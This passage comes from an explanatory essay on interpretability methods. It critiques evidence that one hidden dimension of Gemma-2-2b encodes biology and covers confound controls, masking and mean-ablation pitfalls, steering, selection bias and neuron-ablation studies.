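Chemistry is a better comparison subject than mathematics because its questions, like those in biology, contain long technical words. The result for dimension 2106 is hard to predict because many of its published top tokens, including "ATP", "acids" and "glycerol", belong to biochemistry. High values on "sulfuric" and low ones on "habitat" would suggest that the dimension responds to chemical substances. The reverse would support the biology label. Roh and colleagues have already run chemistry questions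 through the model for dimensions 334 and 987, so the test would need little new work.

### Matching after the fact

When researchers can't write new examples, they can select matched ones from existing data. Zhang and colleagues did this with 14,734 pairs of a gene and an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that can make a gene more active. Laboratory experiments had shown which enhancers affect which genes. Enhancers usually act on nearby genes, and distance alone predicted these effects with an AUC of 0.877. The similarity between the vectors of a model called ChromFound also seemed to predict them well, but its AUC was slightly lower, at 0.868.

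The team then compared each true pair with up to five false pairs at nearly the same distance. ChromFound's AUC fell to 0.533, close to chance. The AUC for a measure of chromatin activity rose from 0.782 to 0.798, so the task was still possible after matching by distance.

A permutation test can also control for a confound by shuffling labels only within groups of similar examples. Genes that are active in the same cells tend to have similar vectors whether or not one regulates the other. To control for this, one of Kendiukhov's tests of gene regulation groups gene pairs by how strongly their activity is correlated and how connected they are, then shuffles the labels within each group.

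In that project, about 27 hypotheses had positive results under their first control, but fewer than 15 remained when the system required them to pass every control. For example, the arrangement of genes in scGPT contained more loops than shuffled vectors did in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue. But none of 24 layer tests was significant under a stricter control that kept each gene's number of neighbours and shuffled which genes they were.

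Other signals remain after a confound is controlled for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting position alone. To test for this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

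For dimension 2106, a researcher could group content words by frequency, position and whether the tokenizer splits them, then shuffle the label "biological" within each group. Every occurrence of a word should keep the same label, because repeated occurrences aren't independent, just as tokens from one prompt aren't. If the real difference between biological and other words is larger than nearly all the shuffled differences, these three properties don't explain it.

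## Does the model use the dimension?

The tests described so far only measure activations, so a dimension could pass all of them and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the dimension's value while the model runs and check whether the model's answers change. The result can depend heavily on the value they choose.

### Zero is not always neutral

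Masking a unit sets it to zero, which is close to the resting value of many neurons. A hidden dimension, however, can be far from zero on every token, so masking it removes more than its response to particular words.

Suppose a dimension averages 10 over all kinds of text and 14 over biology questions, and has a value of 40 on "ATP". The 40 consists of a constant offset of 10, a shift of 4 for biology questions, and 26 for this word.

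| New value on "ATP" | Offset (10) | Shift for biology (4) | Response to the word (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | gone | gone | gone |
| 10, the average over all text | stays | gone | gone |
| 14, the average over biology questions | stays | stays | gone |

Only the last column concerns biological vocabulary. Replacing the dimension's value with the biology average removes only that part, whereas a loss of accuracy after masking could come from any of the three parts.

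Losing the offset can do a lot of damage because of normalisation. The next table shows a four-dimensional toy model that rescales each vector so that its squared values average 1.

| | Vector | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (100, 3, 4, 0) | (2.00, 0.06, 0.08, 0) |
| Dimension 1 set to zero | (0, 3, 4, 0) | (0, 1.20, 1.60, 0) |
| Dimension 1 set to its average, 98 | (98, 3, 4, 0) | (2.00, 0.06, 0.08, 0) |

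After masking, the other dimensions reach the next block at 20 times their usual size. The block learned its weights on inputs of the usual size, so the model may fail on text on any subject. The same change in scale may explain why zeroing the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B ruins its predictions, while replacing them with their averages has almost no effect.

Replacing a dimension's values with an average can also mislead. For Gemma's dimension 535, using a single average for all tokens would erase the spike on the opening marker, and the test would again measure damage to the model's basic operation. Steering leaves the offset in place, but it can push a dimension beyond any value it has on real text.

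### Masking one dimension at a time

Roh and colleagues masked one dimension at a time, at the output of every layer but not in the starting vector, and tested the model on the 50 evaluation questions for each subject. Without masking, Gemma-2-2b-it answers 56.53% of these questions correctly, and Qwen-3-8b, a larger model from Alibaba, answers 73.30% correctly.

For each subject, the dimensions were ranked by how much accuracy fell, and each dimension's rank was then averaged over the 57 subjects. The largest drop from a single dimension is 14.56 points for Gemma and 51.33 for Qwen. Qwen's accuracy is then 21.97%, below the 25% expected from choosing at random among four options. A model that had lost only its knowledge of a subject could still choose at random, so Qwen is probably often failing to give a valid answer.

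Picking the worst result in each subject also exaggerates the losses. With 50 questions, each one is worth two percentage points, and masking can flip an answer for reasons unrelated to the subject. For example, if a model gives B only a slightly higher probability than C, any small disturbance may change its answer.

Suppose that masking an inert dimension flips one answer in 50 on average, and that a flip is as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. The numbers of flips in each direction then follow Poisson distributions (the usual ones for counts of rare events), each with a mean of 0.5. The probability of a net loss of at least four correct answers is about 0.0011. Across 2,304 dimensions, that gives an expected 2.6 such losses per subject, so masking two or three inert dimensions would appear to lower the score by at least 8 points.

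This example probably overstates the role of chance in Gemma's results. The example also predicts that about 615 dimensions would raise accuracy by at least two points, but only 38 of the ranks in Roh and colleagues' averages do so. About 180 ranks lower accuracy by more than two points. If chance raises accuracy as often as it lowers it, roughly a fifth of those 180 losses are chance, and a loss of 14.56 points is far too large to be due to chance.

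### Choosing by size avoids the bias

Roh and colleagues also masked the dimensions they had selected by importance score. They computed that score on the separate identification questions, so chance results on the evaluation questions could not affect a dimension's rank. The averages for these dimensions are therefore free of the bias.

| Rank | Gemma, ranked by loss | Gemma, ranked by size | Qwen, ranked by loss | Qwen, ranked by size |
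|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.56 | 11.40 | 51.33 | 37.55 |
| 2 | 9.72 | 5.23 | 34.63 | 49.91 |
| 5 | 5.82 | 3.37 | 9.86 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 4.14 | 3.37 | 4.32 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.73 |

The loss of 11.40 points when Gemma's largest dimension is masked is strong evidence that the model depends on that dimension. But Roh and colleagues name the largest dimension for four subjects (biology, mathematics, chemistry and computer science), and it is dimension 334 in all of them. Masking it removes its spike on the opening marker and its large offset, as well as the smaller signal for the topic, and the loss could come from any of these.

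In Qwen, masking either of the two largest dimensions severely damages performance, while masking the fifth largest has almost no effect. We would expect this if the damage came from masking a few massive activations. If large dimensions generally encoded particular subjects, masking the fifth largest should also hurt performance.

Setting a dimension of Gemma to zero clearly tends to do more damage when the dimension is large. The 100 largest dimensions include 95% of the five most damaging ones and 79% of the top 20, whereas 100 dimensions chosen at random would include about 4%. However, some of this relationship follows from the method, because setting a dimension to zero is a bigger change if its usual value is 115 than if it is 1. Changing every dimension by the same amount would be a fairer comparison.

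### A subject's own dimensions against another's

Roh and colleagues tested whether the damage is specific to a subject. They compared masking a dimension from the subject's own list with masking the dimension at the same rank in the list of another subject chosen at random.

| Rank by size | Loss from the subject's own dimension | Loss from another subject's dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.23 | 1.86 |
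| 5 | 3.37 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 3.37 | 1.75 |
| 15 | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.21 |

(The 5.23 appears as the loss for rank 2 in one of their tables and for rank 3 in another, so one of the labels may be wrong.)

At every rank, masking a subject's own dimension lowers accuracy more than masking another subject's. This is the best evidence in the study that some large dimensions matter more for one subject than for others. The difference at rank 5 is 1.48 points, or about 42 of the 2,850 questions. Roh and colleagues give no margin of error, but if masking such a dimension flips three answers per subject at random, the standard error of the difference is about 0.65 points, so a difference of 1.48 would be fairly unlikely by chance.

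The comparison is weak evidence about biology, though, because the subjects' lists of largest dimensions overlap so much. Dimensions 334, 1393, 1645 and 1068 are the four largest, in that order, for both high school biology and high school mathematics. If the test used mathematics as the other subject for biology, it would compare dimension 1645 with itself at rank 3. At rank 5, it would compare dimension 1570, which responds to content words in any subject, with dimension 535, which has the spike on the marker, and neither of these is a biology detector.

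Dimension 2106 is seventh on the biology list, a rank the table skips. The study's text and tables give no result for masking 2106 alone, in biology or any other subject. Roh and colleagues should have these results, since they masked every dimension and tested the effect on every subject. The 57 losses for dimension 2106 would be more informative about the biology claim than any of the published averages.

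If the model relies on dimension 2106 for biology, the losses should be largest in high school biology, college biology and related subjects such as anatomy and virology. The same check on dimension 1046 should show the largest losses in mathematics, and on 1807 in computer science. If the losses for each dimension fell mostly in its own subject, general damage to the model could not explain the pattern. Measuring the probability the model gives to the right answer could also reveal changes too small to flip any of 50 answers.

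### Steering on exam questions

Roh and colleagues' second intervention was steering. For each subject, they averaged the model's activations on the identification questions it answered correctly and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. This vector is meant to point from wrong answers towards right ones, not from other subjects towards biology. They added it either to all 2,304 dimensions or only to the largest ones in that subject.

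Steering only the largest dimensions raised Gemma's accuracy by 3.09 points on average, compared with 1.51 for steering all of them. It did better in 34 subjects and worse in 5, with 18 ties.

These figures are the best results for each subject on the evaluation questions. Roh and colleagues tried ten steering strengths with all dimensions. With only the largest dimensions, they tried the same ten strengths for each of five set sizes, from 100 to 500. The second method therefore had 50 settings instead of ten, which gave it more chances to produce a high score by luck.

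Trying more settings can raise the best score by luck alone. Suppose steering does nothing useful, and each setting flips one answer in 50 at random, independently of the other settings. The best of ten settings would gain 3.0 points on average, and the best of 50 would gain 4.8. The difference of about 1.7 points is slightly larger than the one Roh and colleagues report. Real settings are not independent, so luck contributes less than this calculation suggests. In formal logic, for instance, steering all dimensions lost 8 points even at the best strength, which would almost never happen with ten independent tries.

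They also report results with the number of dimensions fixed for all subjects, which leaves ten strengths for each method.

| Dimensions steered | Average gain (points) | Subjects better / worse / tied against steering all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.47 | 20 / 16 / 21 |
| 200 | 1.61 | 23 / 17 / 17 |
| 300 | 1.86 | 19 / 12 / 26 |
| 400 | 1.86 | 18 / 14 / 25 |
| 500 | 2.07 | 21 / 11 / 25 |
| All 2,304 | 1.51 | |

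The advantage disappears with 100 dimensions and is 0.56 points with 500, or about 16 questions out of 2,850. Steering a fifth of the dimensions therefore works at least as well as steering all of them, but much of the larger 1.58-point advantage comes from tuning.

In high school biology, steering the selected dimensions gained 6 points, or three questions, while steering all dimensions gained nothing. Results on the same subject were mixed in the other four models. Steering all dimensions gained more in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct (14 points against 12) and Qwen-3-8b (4 against 2). Steering the selected dimensions gained more in Llama-3.1-8b-it (4 against 2), and the two methods tied in Gemma-2-9b-it.

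Each test moves at least 100 dimensions at once, so even a large and reliable gain would not show what dimension 2106 does. A direct test would raise 2106 alone while the model continues a neutral sentence, such as "The teacher wrote on the board". If the dimension promotes biology, biological continuations should become more likely, and raising dimension 1570 or a random dimension by the same amount should not have this effect.

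### Cleaner contrasts in neurons

Gurnee and colleagues have run such tests on neurons. They set individual context neurons, found with sparse probes, to zero on every token and measured the change in the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. In a model with 70 million parameters, zeroing one neuron for French raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and hardly changed it in other contexts. Evidence of this kind is missing for dimension 2106.

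In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has more than 40 times as many neurons, so each one probably affects the loss less. A test with 50 exam questions would almost certainly miss an effect that small. A null result for dimension 2106 would therefore be hard to interpret unless the test used a sensitive measure and plenty of text.

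*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested sets of neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of slightly different inputs with different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is".

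In one study, researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between a pair of inputs by the answer's sensitivity to that neuron. A neuron scores high only if it responds to the difference between the inputs and influences the answer. The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested them on a different task, replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the other input of the pair.

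| Source of the neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 across domains. The difference for social reasoning alone could be due to chance. This design avoids the main weaknesses of the exam study, because the researchers chose the neurons using one task, tested them on another, and measured the damage inside and outside the domain.

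The values from the other input remove information and also push the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used averages or zeros instead in one model, performance fell less but the pattern was the same. Replacing the values of language neurons lowered performance on other language tasks by 19.6 points with the original method, 6.2 with averages and 8.5 with zeros. Performance in other domains fell by less than one point with all three methods. The effects of zeros and averages may differ much more for hidden dimensions with large offsets.

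These results make it more plausible that a model has specialised parts, but they add little support for a biology dimension. The domains are broad kinds of thinking, not school subjects, and the units are sets of 1,311 to 2,523 neurons. The contrast between domains also weakened as the sets grew. In one model, disabling the top 0.05% of neurons lowered scores by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 across domains, while disabling the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6.

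### Medical neurons

Two studies removed neurons associated with medicine, the subject closest to biology in these experiments. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) identified neurons in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models that were active on biomedical papers. Zeroing the top 1% of these neurons reduced performance on medical tests, including MMLU's college biology questions, by 20% on average. Zeroing the top 5% reduced it by 62.6%, and zeroing all of them reduced it by 93%.

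Those figures cover only medical tests. Neurons that are active on biomedical papers include ones that handle grammar, punctuation and other features of scientific articles, so removing all of them would presumably ruin the model's performance on law and history too.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied six models in which each layer has many small feed-forward blocks and sends each token to only a few of them. For each domain, they ranked the neurons in these blocks by the size of their contributions and zeroed the top 10% in every layer. Zeroing the top neurons for code reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in every model.

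The effect was milder on the medical sets. Scores on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe, fell by 4.8 to 38.0 points in five models. Removing 10% of neurons at random usually lowered scores much less. Across all domains, the targeted removal led to a lower score in 94 of 96 comparisons.

The two exceptions came from the sixth model, Qwen1.5, whose PubMedQA score rose from 14.6% to 35.4% or 46.4%, depending on which of two medical sets Zhou and colleagues removed. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. With the first set removed, it answered "no" to 481. Its medical knowledge had not improved, since always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2%. A change in exam accuracy after an intervention can reflect a preference for certain answers. The same risk arises when a model has to reply with a single letter.

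The random control shows that removing a random 10% of neurons would not do the same damage. But Zhou and colleagues tested each set only on tasks from its own domain, and the sets included neurons that also ranked high for other domains. The neurons with the largest contributions might therefore be important for almost every task. To rule this out, one would have to test the model on code with the medical neurons removed, and on medicine with the code neurons removed.

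### When an intervention misleads

Even if intervening on a dimension clearly changes the output, the model may not normally use that dimension. The intervention can create a combination of values that never occurs on real text, a problem Makelov and colleagues drew attention to in 2023.

Suppose a toy model has two hidden dimensions and represents a biological word as (6, 8) and an ordinary word as (0, 0). Dimension 1 separates the two words perfectly. A later neuron computes 0.8 × (dimension 1) − 0.6 × (dimension 2), and the model's answer depends on this neuron alone. The neuron outputs 0 for both words, so the model gives the same answer for each.

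| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Input to the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological word | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Ordinary word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological word, dimension 1 masked | 0 | 8 | −4.8 |
| Ordinary word, dimension 1 raised to 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |

The neuron receives the same input for both words, so the difference between them has no effect on the answer. Yet masking dimension 1 changes the answer on biological words, and raising it changes the answer on ordinary words. A researcher who ran both tests would conclude that the model uses dimension 1 to recognise biology.

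The neuron does read dimension 1, but only together with dimension 2, which cancels the biological signal exactly. Using realistic values doesn't solve the problem, because 0 and 6 are both normal values for dimension 1 and only the combination with dimension 2 is abnormal.

Replacing the whole vector, from (6, 8) to (0, 0), reveals the error because the neuron's input stays at zero. Changing both values therefore has less effect than changing dimension 1 alone seemed to have. For dimension 2106, a researcher could replace that value alone, then replace all 2,304 values at the same token and layer, and compare the effects. If replacing the single value had the larger effect, that result would be suspect.

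Masking can also miss a dimension that the model uses if another dimension carries the same information. Masking both at once would reveal this, but the researcher would need to know which other dimension to mask.

### Which words does the unit promote?

Researchers can also examine a unit's effect on the output without running the model. A language model multiplies its final vector by a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. This gives each entry a score, and entries with higher scores are more likely to come next. Multiplying a unit's direction by the same table shows which entries the unit directly promotes. For dimension 2106, this only requires sorting the vocabulary by the number in position 2106 of each row.

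The check can refine a description based on the text that activates a unit. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens, especially words like "Finally" and "However", and lower the scores of most lowercase ones. They also raise the scores of some lowercase tokens, including "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence.

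Two learned features with similar descriptions show how much the results can differ. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, lists one from the first layer of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, and the other from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b.

| | GPT-2 small feature | Gemma-2-2b feature |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "terms related to biological concepts or entities" | "references to specific terms or types related to medicine and biology" |
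| Share of tokens that activate it | 0.010% | 4.152% |
| Most promoted tokens | "biological" (3.60), "biologically" (2.41), "Biological" (2.32), "biology" (2.12) | "CME" (1.12), "CIE" (1.07), "e" (1.03) |
| Most suppressed tokens | "Tickets" (−0.76), "Ticket" (−0.74) | "ness" (−1.16), "n" (−1.05) |

The GPT-2 feature promotes clearly related words. The Gemma feature promotes capital letters and fragments with no obvious connection to medicine, and it is active on about one token in 24, which is a lot for a specialised vocabulary, so its description may be wrong. But the check covers only a unit's direct effect on the output, and a feature in layer 5 could instead pass information about medicine to the 20 or so later layers.

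A good result can also mislead, because GPT-2 uses the same table to turn words into starting vectors and to score the next word. A feature in the first layer that only recognises "biological" may point in nearly the same direction as that word's row, and the check would then return the word that activated the feature. That would be weak evidence that the feature helps predict the next word, since "biological" rarely follows itself.

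Gemma 2 uses the same vocabulary table to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the number that gives "glycerol" its starting value in dimension 2106 also determines how strongly the dimension promotes "glycerol" at the end. If the dimension promoted biological words most strongly, this would show that the table gives those words high values in that dimension, but not that any of the 26 layers in between uses the dimension.
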